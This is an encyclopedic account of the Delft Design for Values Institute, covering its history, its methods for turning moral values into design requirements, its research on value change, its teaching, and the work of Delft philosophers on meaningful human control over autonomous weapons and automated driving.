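# The Delft Design for Values Institute: founding, people and later development

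## Ethics of technology at Delft before the institute, 1995–2016

The Delft Design for Values Institute is an interfaculty institute at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. It opened in March 2017 to help engineers and designers practise Design for Values, which means explicitly considering moral and social values, such as safety, privacy or justice, at every stage of design. The idea grew out of the university's philosophy section, which had three members in 1995.

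### Kroes and the empirical turn

Peter Kroes arrived at Delft as full professor in 1995. His two colleagues were Henk Zandvoort, who specialised in engineering ethics, and Philip Brey, a young assistant professor in his first job after his doctorate. Brey recalls in *Recent Developments in Dutch and European Philosophy and Ethics of Technology* that Kroes told them philosophers of technology had neglected technology itself. Kroes said they had discussed its consequences in abstract terms and paid little attention to engineering, and he doubted that anyone could understand the consequences of technology without understanding technology itself. He proposed an "empirical turn", in which philosophers would study actual technologies and the work of the engineers who make them in detail.

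The Delft group studied engineering design in order to understand it, drawing on epistemology, ontology and the philosophy of science, but its programme was not yet one in ethics. Philosophers at the University of Twente, where Brey moved in 1996, made a similar turn but remained mainly interested in how technology affects people and society. Eindhoven's programme was closer to Delft's. Delft's focus on design probably mattered more for the later ethics than anyone could have foreseen, because a philosopher who knows how engineers write and use design requirements is well placed to ask whether a moral value could serve as a requirement.

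The department grew from three people to more than 40 by 2019. Ethics had by then taken over much of the field, at times making up as much as 80% of the research in the Dutch departments. Brey attributes this partly to funders, who offered far more money for ethics than for other philosophy of technology, and partly to the technical universities' demand for ethics teaching from the late 1990s. Brey was a participant, but his account agrees with the memory of a colleague, Ibo van de Poel, who later directed the institute. Van de Poel told the university's news site that he found "a handful of philosophers" at Delft in 1998 and that there are now dozens. According to Delta's *Professor of Excellence is a philosopher in a science world*, he had studied and taken his doctorate at Twente. At Delft he rose from assistant professor to associate professor in 2007 and full professor in 2012, and he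 names Kroes, his first boss there, as a model.

### A joint centre for ethics

In 2007 the technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente formed a federation, 3TU, and invited their research groups to propose joint centres of excellence. The three philosophy departments, which had all just received excellent marks in external reviews, proposed one. Kroes, Brey, Anthonie Meijers of Eindhoven and Jeroen van den Hoven, a Delft professor who worked on the ethics of information technology, founded the centre, 3TU.Ethics.

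Van den Hoven was its first scientific director, from 2007 to 2013, according to *Jeroen van den Hoven*, a profile by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Brey succeeded him, followed by Meijers. According to Delta, Van de Poel was managing director from 2006 to 2009. His start date is a year before the official founding, so it presumably includes the preparations.

3TU became 4TU on 27 May 2016, according to the federation's announcement, *Wageningen University joins 3TU* (4TU.Federation, 2016). Brey gives 2018. The confusion arises because the ethics centre, 4TU.Ethics, took the new name along with the federation, but Wageningen's philosophers officially joined it only in January 2018, according to the federation's report for that year. 4TU.Federation's *Annual Report 2016* (2017) describes the centre as still exploring whether to bring them in.

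The centre also trained researchers, starting a doctoral programme in 2010 with the help of an €800,000 grant from the Dutch Research Council (NWO). By 2016 the programme had nineteen candidates, seven of them at Delft. The centre also paid all or part of the salaries of several assistant professors, whose duties included liaison with engineering programmes. In 2016 the researchers it funded included Filippo Santoni de Sio, who later worked with Van den Hoven on meaningful human control of autonomous systems.

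### From values to design requirements

The idea of designing with values in mind originated outside Delft. From the early 1990s, Batya Friedman and colleagues in the United States developed value sensitive design, a method for taking stakeholders' values into account when designing information systems. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) describes the method's three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work identifies the values and the people that a technology affects. Empirical work gathers evidence on those people's views, and technical work examines how a system supports or undermines the values, or how a new one should support them. Designers are supposed to go back and forth between the three. Stakeholders include people who never use the system, such as patients whose records are kept in hospital software that only staff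 log in to.

Van den Hoven took up this approach and spoke of the "front loading of ethics" in *Values, Design and Information Technology*, meaning that moral values should be introduced during research and development. He also used engineering terms, describing his work on his University of Amsterdam profile page as construing moral values as "non-functional requirements that can be decomposed and specified". In software engineering, a functional requirement states what a system must do, such as retrieve a patient's file. A non-functional requirement states a quality the system must have as it does this, such as speed or reliability. If privacy is a non-functional requirement, engineers can break it down into parts, build to them and check the result.

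Van de Poel's 2013 chapter "Translating Values into Design Requirements" set out a method for breaking values down. He proposed a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Norms state what respecting a value involves in a given setting. In his example of housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, and the norms include enough living space and a laying nest for each hen. To meet the living space norm, a cage must have at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of its area. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture he gave on the method, repeats these figures.

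Van de Poel calls moving down the hierarchy specification. To move up, the designer asks what each requirement is for. The 450 cm² requirement is for the sake of living space, which in turn is for the sake of welfare. Neither step is a logical deduction, because the meaning of "welfare" does not determine a number of square centimetres and several specifications may be defensible. Van de Poel therefore required in the chapter that each norm be an appropriate response to the value and that the norms together be enough to do it justice.

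The hen example shows why such a check is needed. Compassion in World Farming's *Enriched cages do not meet the welfare needs of laying hens* (2026) cites measurements according to which a hen needs on average 670 cm² to stand, 1,190 cm² to dustbathe and 1,316 cm² to turn around. The organisation campaigns against cages, and here it is criticising the newer "enriched" cage with 750 cm² per bird. Still, if the measurements are roughly right, 450 cm² is about a third of what a hen needs to turn around. Hens in a shared cage can use each other's floor space, but at that density there is none to spare even when they all stand still. Van de Poel used figures such as 450 cm² to illustrate specification and did not need to defend them. The hierarchy provides a way to locate the fault. The norm of enough living space looks sound, but 450 cm² per hen does not satisfy it.

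The three-level diagram has no place for deciding what a value means, which designers must do before they derive norms from it. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) calls this step conceptualisation and discusses it at length, using privacy in a health app as the example. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little information as possible and delete it after a time. If privacy means control over one's own information, the app may collect more, but it needs an interface through which users grant and withdraw consent. If privacy means that information flows only where the context makes it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must set rules about data flows beforehand and build them into the app. Two teams could therefore both claim to have designed for privacy and deliver quite different apps.

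A listener at the lecture asked whether someone who cared about animal welfare would refuse to design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the choice of what to design is morally important and said that his approach does not cover it. This is a major limitation, because designers can use the hierarchy to improve a cage or to show that it falls short of its own stated value, but only after the decision to build one has been made.

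Practice has also lagged behind the theory. Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI systems and found that only one reported repeating any phase of the design. Most of the technical work translated values into requirements, usually with little explanation of how. Values hierarchies were among the more structured attempts they found.

### Moral values and mere preferences

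Friedman and her co-author David Hendry define values as what people find important in their lives, with a focus on ethics and morality. This definition is too broad, because people find all sorts of things important. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* mentions authors who count morning tea and a walk in the woods among them.

The best-known version of the objection came from Noëmi Manders-Huits, then a member of Delft's own ethics and philosophy of technology group, in *What values in design?* (2011). She argued that value sensitive design has no means of telling moral values from preferences. If designers ask stakeholders what they care about and then build it in, they move from a fact about people to a conclusion about what ought to be done, and the method does not justify this step. She wanted an explicit ethical theory to supply the missing standard.

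The Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability. A product is socially accepted if the relevant stakeholders accept it, and morally acceptable if it respects the relevant moral values. Design for Values aims at both, so designers must listen to stakeholders and then check whether the values they hear can be morally justified. The institute gives the example of a stakeholder with racist values, which cannot be morally justified and should play no part in the design.

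This answers the charge as Manders-Huits put it. Once the method treats stakeholders' values as evidence to examine rather than as the standard, it does not infer what is right from what people happen to want. But the racist stakeholder is an easy case. The institute defines a moral value as one that moral reasons support promoting, so the difficulty becomes deciding what counts as a moral reason. Its glossary gives affordability as an example of a stakeholder value that need not be a moral value. That seems right for a luxury car, but a poor household could fairly reply that the affordability of insulin or eggs is a matter of justice, and the definitions do not settle who is correct.

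Someone therefore has to decide which values count, which sharpens another complaint. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, Jacobs (2020) lists among the weaknesses of value sensitive design that its practitioners can claim a moral authority they have not earned. Van de Poel recognises this danger and denies that designers or their clients may make the decision alone. He proposes that the people concerned deliberate together, and says they might agree on a set of requirements even while they disagree about the values behind them. He also warns that where stakeholders merely bargain, the powerful tend to win and future generations go unheard. Deliberation is better than bargaining, but it also excludes those who cannot take part, including future generations and animals such as hens. Van de Poel's reply seems right in principle, but it leaves designers without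 the standard for hard cases that Manders-Huits had asked for.

### Responsible innovation and the Handbook

While philosophers argued about this, Van den Hoven was persuading funders to support responsible innovation, the policy and research aim of steering innovation towards society's needs and values while it is still under way. TU Delft's *Spreading the Responsible Innovation Approach* credits him with initiating NWO's programme on the subject in 2005, and he chaired it until 2016. According to a notice from Maastricht University, teams applying for the 2016 call's grants of €125,000 to €500,000 had to combine the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences and include at least one private partner. The programme also became a major source of funding for the ethics centre. The 4TU.Federation reported that the centre's members raised €5.63 million in 2016, including €2.37 million from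 the programme.

In 2011 Van den Hoven chaired an expert group for the European Commission. Its report, *Options for Strengthening Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), compared four policies, starting with business as usual. It favoured better voluntary, flexible coordination without more legislation, as the UK Research Integrity Office noted in *European Commission report on responsible research and innovation*. TU Delft states that the report was the basis for the Commission's decision to devote about €500 million of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, to responsible research and innovation. Brey also writes that Van den Hoven successfully lobbied the Commission.

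Both of those accounts come from his own circle. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), in *An unfinished journey?*, trace the idea to the Commission, where von Schomberg worked, and describe how the original vision later came to centre on five "keys", including gender. Van den Hoven seems to have had real influence, but he was one of several people promoting the idea. *Global challenges, Dutch solutions* (2019) argues that the Dutch model's reliance on harmony between companies, government and universities made it less able to challenge how they deal with one another. A scheme that requires a company in every team also seems unlikely to fund many projects that conclude the product should not exist, the same blind spot the listener found in the hen cage.

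In 2015, Van den Hoven, Van de Poel and their colleague Pieter Vermaas brought the Delft work together in the *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design*, which they edited. It proposed "design for values" as a common name for approaches that had developed separately, and covered them by value and by field of application. In his chapter, *Design for values in engineering*, Van de Poel (2015) observed that values have probably always played a role in engineering, but implicitly and unsystematically. He wrote that engineers would have to learn to discover the relevant values, translate them into engineering characteristics, choose between designs that serve different values to different degrees, and verify that the finished design embodies the values they intended.

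The hierarchy helps designers translate values into requirements, but choosing between conflicting values is harder. A lighter car, for example, uses less energy but leaves less room for airbags and other safety features. Van de Poel later surveyed ways to handle such conflicts, including weighing the values on a common scale, setting a minimum for each, specifying one of them differently so that they no longer conflict, and inventing a design that avoids the conflict. Engineers had long experience with some values, especially safety, and almost none with others, such as democracy. Tools developed for one value also don't always work for another. A life-cycle analysis, which measures a product's environmental burden, may be of no use to someone designing for responsibility. When the institute opened in 2017, one of its tasks was to promote exchange between the scattered fields working on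 different values.

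## The founding of the institute and its first term, 2017–2022

A member's blog post of March 2017, TU Delft's *Joining Design for Values Institute*, announced the institute's opening and named four research themes: value operationalisation (turning values into things engineers can build and check), value assessment (finding out whether a design realises them), value dynamics (how values change over time) and value conflict. Pieter Vermaas, a co-editor of the 2015 Handbook, helped launch the institute. According to TU Delft's *Dr. P.E. Vermaas*, he took his doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics before turning to engineering design methods.

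### The case for an institute and its founders

The Delft Design for Values Institute argues on its website that designing for values requires knowledge of design, of moral theory and of the particular technology. At Delft, people with this knowledge work in different faculties. For example, a computer scientist who knows exactly how a program ranks news stories may have no training in what makes influence over a reader objectionable, and a philosopher who writes about manipulation may never have seen such a program's code.

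The institute's mission is to lead the world in knowledge of Design for Values, to spread the approach to other disciplines and to help people exchange experience of it. In the long term, it aims for every engineer, researcher and student at TU Delft to be able to design for values and to account for their design choices.

Four faculties founded the institute, although its website now lists five: Architecture and the Built Environment; Industrial Design Engineering; Electrical Engineering, Mathematics and Computer Science; and Technology, Policy and Management (TPM), where the philosophers work. Civil Engineering and Geosciences joined in 2019, according to the institute's notice *Faculty of Civil Engineering & Geo Sciences Joins Delft Design for Values* (2019), so that five of the university's eight faculties then took part. The notice gives geothermal energy and carbon dioxide storage as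 reasons, since both raise the question of what counts as responsible use of the deep underground.

### Seed grants and playground meetings

Van den Hoven was scientific director and Vermaas executive director. The management team consists of representatives of the faculties, and the advisory board has members from science, business and civil society, according to the institute's *People & Organisation*. Members of the institute met monthly at "playground meetings", where researchers presented work in progress to colleagues from other faculties.

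The institute also gave seed grants each year to projects that involved researchers from at least two faculties. Projects could spend the money on workshops, small experiments, teaching materials, guest researchers or preparing larger grant applications. The institute announced the winners without giving amounts, but the permitted uses suggest modest sums. The 2018 call led to five projects, according to the institute's *DDfV Institute Funds 5 New Seed Projects*, and the 2019 call to three more, according to its *Three new seed projects funded by DDfV Institute*.

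Architecture and industrial design each took part in six of these eight projects, and computer science in three. TPM, the philosophers' faculty, took part in only two, one on spatial justice and one on the energy transition in port cities. This is surprising for an institute whose founders wanted to bring philosophy together with design and engineering, although the other six teams could still read moral philosophy themselves and hear from philosophers at the playground meetings.

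The institute's *Research through Design for Values* (2018) describes one of the earlier seed projects. Its researchers made cards for eleven values discussed in the Handbook and used them to interview the key people in seven Delft design projects. In projects that began with a technology, the interviewees mostly connected values with the team and the prototype, and the work aimed to empower other designers and researchers. In projects that began with users' needs, the values came from the users, and the work aimed to empower those users. Seven interviews with project leaders are weak evidence of what users themselves value, but the result does suggest that any team promising "empowerment" could usefully ask who will be empowered.

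Port cities became a recurring subject. In *A Call for Value Literacy in Port City Transitions*, Hein, Mulder and Sennema (2021) assessed six projects developed within the institute and PortCityFutures, a research group of the universities of Leiden, Delft and Rotterdam. They argue that people who negotiate over a port often do not state, or even notice, the values behind their positions. They use "value literacy" to mean the ability to recognise one's own values and put them into words in a discussion.

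### Building in a value and checking the result

In December 2018 the institute began a series of lunch lectures on its four themes. Van de Poel lectured on operationalisation, using his example of hen housing. The institute's account of the lecture also includes a case from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum in which, as with the health app, the design depends on what privacy means. Designers of hospital record software might restrict each field of data to authorised staff. A critic who takes privacy to mean control could reply that only the patient should have access by default. That default would need an exception for patients who arrive unconscious.

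Van de Poel also suggested using his hierarchy of values, norms and requirements to find where stakeholders disagree. Each stakeholder draws up a version, and a designer compares them. Two people who both want privacy may disagree about what it means or, if they agree on that, about how much convenience to give up for it. The hierarchy can keep them from arguing about the wrong point, though it does not resolve the dispute.

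A listener then raised the example of efficient light bulbs. The bulbs used less electricity, but people installed more lamps, so the savings were smaller than expected. An engineer could therefore meet every requirement for the bulb without achieving the sustainability it was designed for. Van de Poel accepted that designing for values often means looking beyond the product. The approach he had presented breaks requirements down to the level of components, but whether a design has realised a value can be judged only from the whole system, including its users.

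This is the problem of value assessment, on which the institute had made less progress. At an early playground meeting, members asked how designers can know that they have succeeded, and the institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* concedes that "more work needs to be done on that". In *Validation of design for value in social design projects*, a Delft master's thesis with Vermaas on the examining committee, Moll (2021) proposed testing designers' claims by requiring them to specify the claimed value in terms of effects on people's behaviour, justify that specification and provide evidence that the effects occur. For the light bulb, designers would have to state what households will do with their lighting and then measure it.

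Moll applied the framework to five social design projects, and the designers said they found the analysis meaningful. Their approval is encouraging, but it does not show that the framework leads to better designs. Its main merit is that it makes vague claims to have promoted wellbeing or justice much harder to defend. Four years after the institute opened, Moll wrote that the field still lacked such frameworks.

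### The 2020 symposium and conflicts between values

TU Delft chose Design for Values as the theme of its 178th anniversary, which it celebrated on 10 January 2020. It gave an honorary doctorate to Batya Friedman, whose value sensitive design the Delft philosophers had taken up and criticised. Van de Poel nominated her, according to TU Delft's *Teslas, vegan burgers and democracy*. The other honorary doctorate went to Marco Steinberg, founder of the Helsinki Design Lab, who works on redesigning public institutions. The institute organised the morning symposium, which had speakers from six faculties and panels on value conflict and value dynamics.

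Members of the institute were optimistic about resolving conflicts between values. According to its report of the early playground meeting, conflicts arise only between the practices that embody values, never between the values themselves. If so, designers can remove a conflict by changing the practice. Van den Hoven, for example, argues that engineers should look for computer systems that protect both privacy and security before anyone sacrifices one to the other.

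Design can sometimes resolve a conflict between values. In his anniversary lecture, Paul Hekkert, a professor of industrial design, praised a vegan burger that he said tastes as good as a real hamburger. If he is right about the taste, the vegan burger avoids killing a cow without making the meal less enjoyable, whereas a smaller hamburger would only be a compromise between animal welfare and pleasure.

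Vermaas (2020) also reported harder cases from the symposium in *Embracing value conflicts and dynamics as key drivers for innovation*. Marja Elsinga of the architecture faculty spoke about a plan for one million new homes in the Netherlands. The plan would serve inclusiveness by housing everyone, but it conflicts with sustainability and the protection of nature. Architects can reduce the damage by building upwards, but a million homes still take land and materials.

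Alan Hanjalic, a computer scientist, discussed recommender systems, the software that selects which posts, films or products each person sees. These systems can enclose people in information bubbles. Engineers might prevent this by redesigning the systems, but Hanjalic pointed out that the redesign would conflict with free-market economics and with citizens' autonomy in gathering information. A redesign meant to remove one conflict would therefore create another. A defender of the optimistic view could reply that society should then redesign the market to suit the software, but that is no longer a software engineer's task.

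The claim that values never conflict therefore seems too strong, although it is useful for discouraging people from giving up early. Vermaas asked who would deal with such conflicts if they lie outside computer engineering, and he proposed that researchers from different faculties develop tools together. They could set out the options better than engineers alone. But a choice between commercial freedom and a better-informed public is political, and academics don't have the authority to make it for everyone else.

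### Whether designers can anticipate value change

Friedman described value dynamics within a single day. Teenagers generally keep what is on their phones from their parents, and privacy and growing up are good reasons for that. But in an emergency, safety matters more and the phone should share the information. The other speakers discussed slower changes in the values of whole societies.

Van de Poel argued that technology drives many of these changes by creating morally problematic situations. Social media, for example, made people pay more attention to privacy. Maurice Harteveld, from the architecture faculty, described how architects design cities for freedom, justice and inclusivity as automated vehicles and smartphone apps arrive. Both wanted designers to anticipate which values people will hold in the situations new technology creates.

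Roy Bendor, from industrial design, disagreed. He thought designers should not try to control how values change, because these changes are a sign of how uncertain the future is. In his view, they should use design to imagine possible futures and ask how our values would fare in them.

The early internet supports Bendor's doubts about prediction. Its developers thought it important to keep everything that people posted. Today many people want a right to be forgotten, which the system does not suit, as Van de Poel himself observed in the institute's *How to Ensure that Changing Norms and Values Are Embedded* (2019). The developers probably could not have foreseen this. But speculation about possible futures does not tell engineers what to build, and they have to build the next electricity grid before the uncertainty is gone. Designers should probably anticipate what they can and make things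 that still work reasonably well when they guess wrong. Van de Poel's research project reached much the same conclusion.

### The value change project

In its 2017 call, the European Research Council awarded Van de Poel €2.5 million for a project on value change. The five-year grant paid for three doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, according to TU Delft's *2.5 million euro ERC grant for Ibo van de Poel*. The grant went to Van de Poel and his team at TPM, although the institute welcomed it as a boost to its work on value dynamics.

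The project studied how designers should deal with values that change after a design is finished. Engineers designed many of today's energy and transport systems before sustainability was a central value, and these systems last for decades. Earlier methods, including value sensitive design, tended to assume that a team could establish the relevant values once, during design.

The team combined philosophy with case studies and computer modelling. *Design for changing values*, the project's report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists studies of nuclear energy in France, failed attempts to introduce tidal power in the United Kingdom, household robots and voice assistants. The researchers also developed ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values through large collections of text, even where the writers do not name them.

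Tristan de Wildt and Van de Poel built an agent-based model of how a society negotiates when a technology causes moral problems. In this kind of simulation, many artificial actors follow set rules. Users can vary the society's needs, technologies and values. In *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*, Vetter (2021) describes seeing them present the model at the project's conference in Delft. He found it refreshingly practical but wondered what lessons it offered for practice. His doubt seems fair, because the model can show what follows from the rules its makers chose, but other evidence is needed to show that real societies follow such rules.

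Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, distinguish five kinds of value change:

- A new value emerges, as sustainability did in energy technology.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. Health became relevant to wind turbines when studies found that their noise harmed some neighbours.
- Priorities shift. Car designers first concentrated on protecting the people inside the car and later gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians.
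- The meaning of a value changes. People once thought of privacy mainly as a room of one's own and now think of it mainly as control over data.
- A value receives a new specification. When the European Union outlawed battery cages, animal welfare imposed different requirements on hen housing, even if its meaning and importance had stayed the same.

These categories overlap, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They note that the change in car design could also count as a new specification of safety. The ban on battery cages could equally be a shift in priority from cheap eggs to hen welfare.

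A more serious difficulty is that some of these examples do not seem to involve a change in moral values. The noise of wind turbines disturbed the neighbours' sleep before anyone studied it, and hens needed room to turn around before the law gave them more space. In both cases people learned, or finally admitted, something that had been true all along. The distinction matters because a society's values can also get worse. The researchers recommend flexible technology, such as a thermostat that users can adjust by hand when their values change. But such a thermostat helps a household that stops caring about saving energy as much as one that starts. Designers who track people's values still have to judge whether each change is an improvement.

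The team first advises designers to anticipate changes in values, using scenarios, simulations or even science fiction. Because anticipation will sometimes fail, designers should also test new technology on a small scale, watch how values change throughout its life and redesign it where necessary. They should make technology adaptable, flexible in use and "value robust", meaning that it remains good enough if people later rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently. To find a value-robust design, designers write down several sets of values that people might come to hold and choose the design that scores best on average across them.

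Averaging does not quite achieve this goal. Suppose a team scores two designs out of ten under three possible sets of values. The first design scores 9, 9 and 0, and the second scores 5 each time. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5, but it fails completely if the third set of values prevails. A team that wants a design to be good enough whichever set prevails should first reject any design that scores below an acceptable minimum under any of them, and only then compare averages.

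### Shared work with 4TU.Ethics

The value change project belonged to two networks. The institute called Van de Poel one of its researchers, while the 4TU.Federation presented his team as Delft researchers from 4TU.Ethics, the joint centre of the technical universities. Both descriptions are correct, because many Delft ethicists were active in both organisations. Van den Hoven had been the first director of 4TU.Ethics before he led the institute. Comparing the two organisations' achievements therefore risks counting the same work twice.

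The largest grant of these years went to a consortium that included Delft, not to the institute itself. In 2019 NWO awarded €17.9 million to a ten-year programme called Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies. The consortium consisted of researchers from the universities of Twente, Delft, Eindhoven and Utrecht, according to 4TU.Federation's *Marcel Verweij (WUR) new Scientific Director 4TU.Ethics* (2022). Wageningen University, Leiden University and the University Medical Center Utrecht also take part.

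The programme's researchers are re-examining concepts such as autonomy, justice and responsibility, which new technologies challenge. Their work is directly relevant to Design for Values because a designer who wants to protect autonomy needs to know what it is, and a technology that changes how people make decisions may make the familiar definitions inadequate.

### Teaching Design for Values

The institute aimed to reach every student through teaching. In early 2019 three lecturers compared their experiences at a playground meeting, which the institute described in *Teaching Design for Values to Students Wanting the ‘Right’ Answer* (2019). All three had noticed that students become uneasy when a question has no single best answer. Roberto Rocco, who teaches urban planning, described an exercise in which new master's students draw a good architect or urbanist. About a quarter draw a man with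 thick black glasses like those of the architect Le Corbusier, who in Rocco's view claimed to have all the answers.

The institute proposed a workshop on how to teach design for values, and one took place at the architecture faculty in February 2020. A two-year project followed. Rocco, Thomas and Novas-Ferradás (2022) published the results in *Teaching Design for Values*, an open-access book supported by the institute. Its fourteen chapters, by Delft teachers and authors from elsewhere, cover fields from architecture to artificial intelligence. The editors argue that design education cannot be neutral, and they urge designers to ask whose values a design represents, especially when the people affected are vulnerable or have no voice.

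Rocco's own chapter can teach students who want a right answer that some answers are better than others, even when none is clearly the best. He denies that justice is merely subjective. Following the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, he argues that people can compare competing claims in public discussion and make a city more just without first agreeing on what perfect justice would be. He includes four classroom exercises in which students practise this.

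It is less clear how many students such teaching can reach. At the 2019 meeting, participants asked whether critical reflection on values is possible only in small elective courses, and how a lecturer should grade it. A book can help teachers who already want to cover the subject, but it cannot add the subject to a compulsory course. When the university extended the institute for another five years in December 2022, the institute still listed integrating Design for Values into Delft's educational programmes as an ambition (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2022).

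## Research on meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio, Van den Hoven and colleagues

Two Delft philosophers, Jeroen van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio, were working out what human control over machines would require of a design while members of the institute were asking how to check that a design realises a value. Van den Hoven was the institute's first scientific director. Santoni de Sio took his doctorate in Turin in 2008 and wrote on moral and legal philosophy before he turned to technology, according to his profile at Eindhoven University of Technology. He came to Delft as a postdoctoral researcher in 2012 and became an associate professor.

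### Responsibility gaps and autonomous weapons

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. People normally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control, and a learning machine may act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. According to the Delft philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022), Sparrow considered blaming the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself, and found each option unattractive. Since a just war requires someone to answer for its deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

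The British campaign group Article 36 made "meaningful human control" a central term in the debate on autonomous weapons from 2013, in papers arguing that international law should require such control over every individual attack. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, explain that many governments preferred the phrase to an outright ban because it allowed some autonomy in weapons and did not require diplomats to define autonomy. Campaigners agreed that a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him is not in control, but they had no detailed account of what else control would require.

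### The tracking and tracing conditions

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to give an account of meaningful human control. Van den Hoven conceived the approach, and Santoni de Sio developed it and led the writing. In keeping with Design for Values, they wanted the account to set conditions that engineers could treat as design requirements.

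Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons and was their own. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to help someone in the street but cannot make himself go out does not meet the first requirement, and someone who acts after brainwashing does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven treated an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapted both requirements to it.

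Responsiveness became the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Van den Hoven wrote this part, drawing on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to detect children near a target. The system tracks their presence only if it would report children when there were some and none when there were none. A system can give correct answers without tracking the facts. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The weapon must also act on the reasons the facts give people, so if the presence of children is a reason for the commander to call off the attack, the weapon has to stop.

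The reasons a machine tracks may be those of designers or legislators, so it can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is steering it. The reasons may also be bad. To carry out an unlawful attack, a commander might knowingly choose a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven say that this weapon tracks her reasons and is under her control, which is why she is guilty.

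Ownership became the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, knowing he would drive. With an autonomous system, responsibility may trace back to someone else, such as an engineer. The condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it.

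The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is then a responsibility gap, even though everyone means well and they have all the necessary knowledge between them. Training can close it. For Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, closing such gaps is the main purpose of tracing. They want someone in the chain who is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

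### Both conditions applied to one car

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on "autopilot" hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car could drive itself in some situations, such as on a motorway, but the driver had to stay alert and ready to take over. Tesla said he had ignored several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) used the case in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* to show what the two conditions require.

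The tracking analysis starts by listing the driver's reasons. Some were "proximal", meaning close to the car's behaviour, such as an intention to brake or steer. The car responded to these, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also had a more "distal" reason, his plan to arrive safely, which the car failed to track in two ways. It did not detect that he was in no state to intervene, and later its sensors did not recognise the lorry. A better design would have slowed the car and stopped it in the emergency lane once he failed to react to its requests.

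Applying the tracing condition means looking for one person who both understood the car and accepted responsibility for it. A manufacturer may know the system's limits but pass responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. A driver may accept that responsibility but overestimate the car, or his own ability to retake control, especially if the company sells the feature as "autopilot". If this is what happened in 2016, nobody satisfied the tracing condition and the driver was not fully to blame.

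Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven use the analysis to suggest remedies outside the car as well as inside it. They propose new training and licences for drivers, and separate lanes to keep cyclists away from automated cars that cannot deal with them safely.

For automated cars, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale from proximal to distal, starting with a driver's immediate intentions and moving through plans to the norms and values of society. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a simple rule they built on this scale, under which a car acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel on her way home and fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because her wish to drive now conflicts with safety.

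The rule produces the right result for Lucy, but distance is a poor measure of importance. Suppose she hopes to be home by six and decides on the way to stop for flowers. Her plan to be home by six is more distal than her decision to stop, so the car would apparently have to drive on. Safety should override Lucy's wishes because it matters more, and designers would have to build that judgement into the rule separately.

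### The automated driving project, 2017–2021

The work on cars was part of the project "Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems", which was funded by NWO and run by researchers from TPM and Civil Engineering. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between New Technology and Safety & Responsibility* (2018), an interview that first appeared on the TPM faculty's website, describes Santoni de Sio as "connected" to the institute. The project was therefore not the institute's own, and Civil Engineering had not yet joined the institute when the project began.

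In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) brought together the results of research by philosophers, behavioural scientists and traffic engineers. The researchers studied two arrangements that they expected within 10 to 15 years. In one, a driver switches between manual and automated modes. In the other, a supervisor, possibly at a distance, watches over computer-controlled "pods".

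The philosophers distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap. People may be unable to find anyone to blame, those involved may be unable to explain what the system did, public officials may be unable to account for it, and people may be unable to carry out their duties. An engineer who can fully explain a crash closes only some of these gaps, because the driver may still have had a task that no human could perform.

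The engineers developed a way to score tracing. Assessors rate four things from 0 to 5: whether someone exerts operational control, whether a human is involved, how well that person understands the system, and how well that person understands their own moral responsibility. For each, they take the highest rating that any person achieves, and the final score cannot exceed the lowest of these four ratings. A car with manual and automated modes was rated 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2.

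That result fits the analysis of the Tesla crash, but the method has a flaw. Because assessors take the best rating on each point separately, a manufacturer could score 5 for understanding the car and a driver 5 for accepting responsibility, and the car would pass. The tracing condition rules out dividing the two kinds of understanding between people in this way. Assessors should score each person on both and then choose the person whose weaker score is highest.

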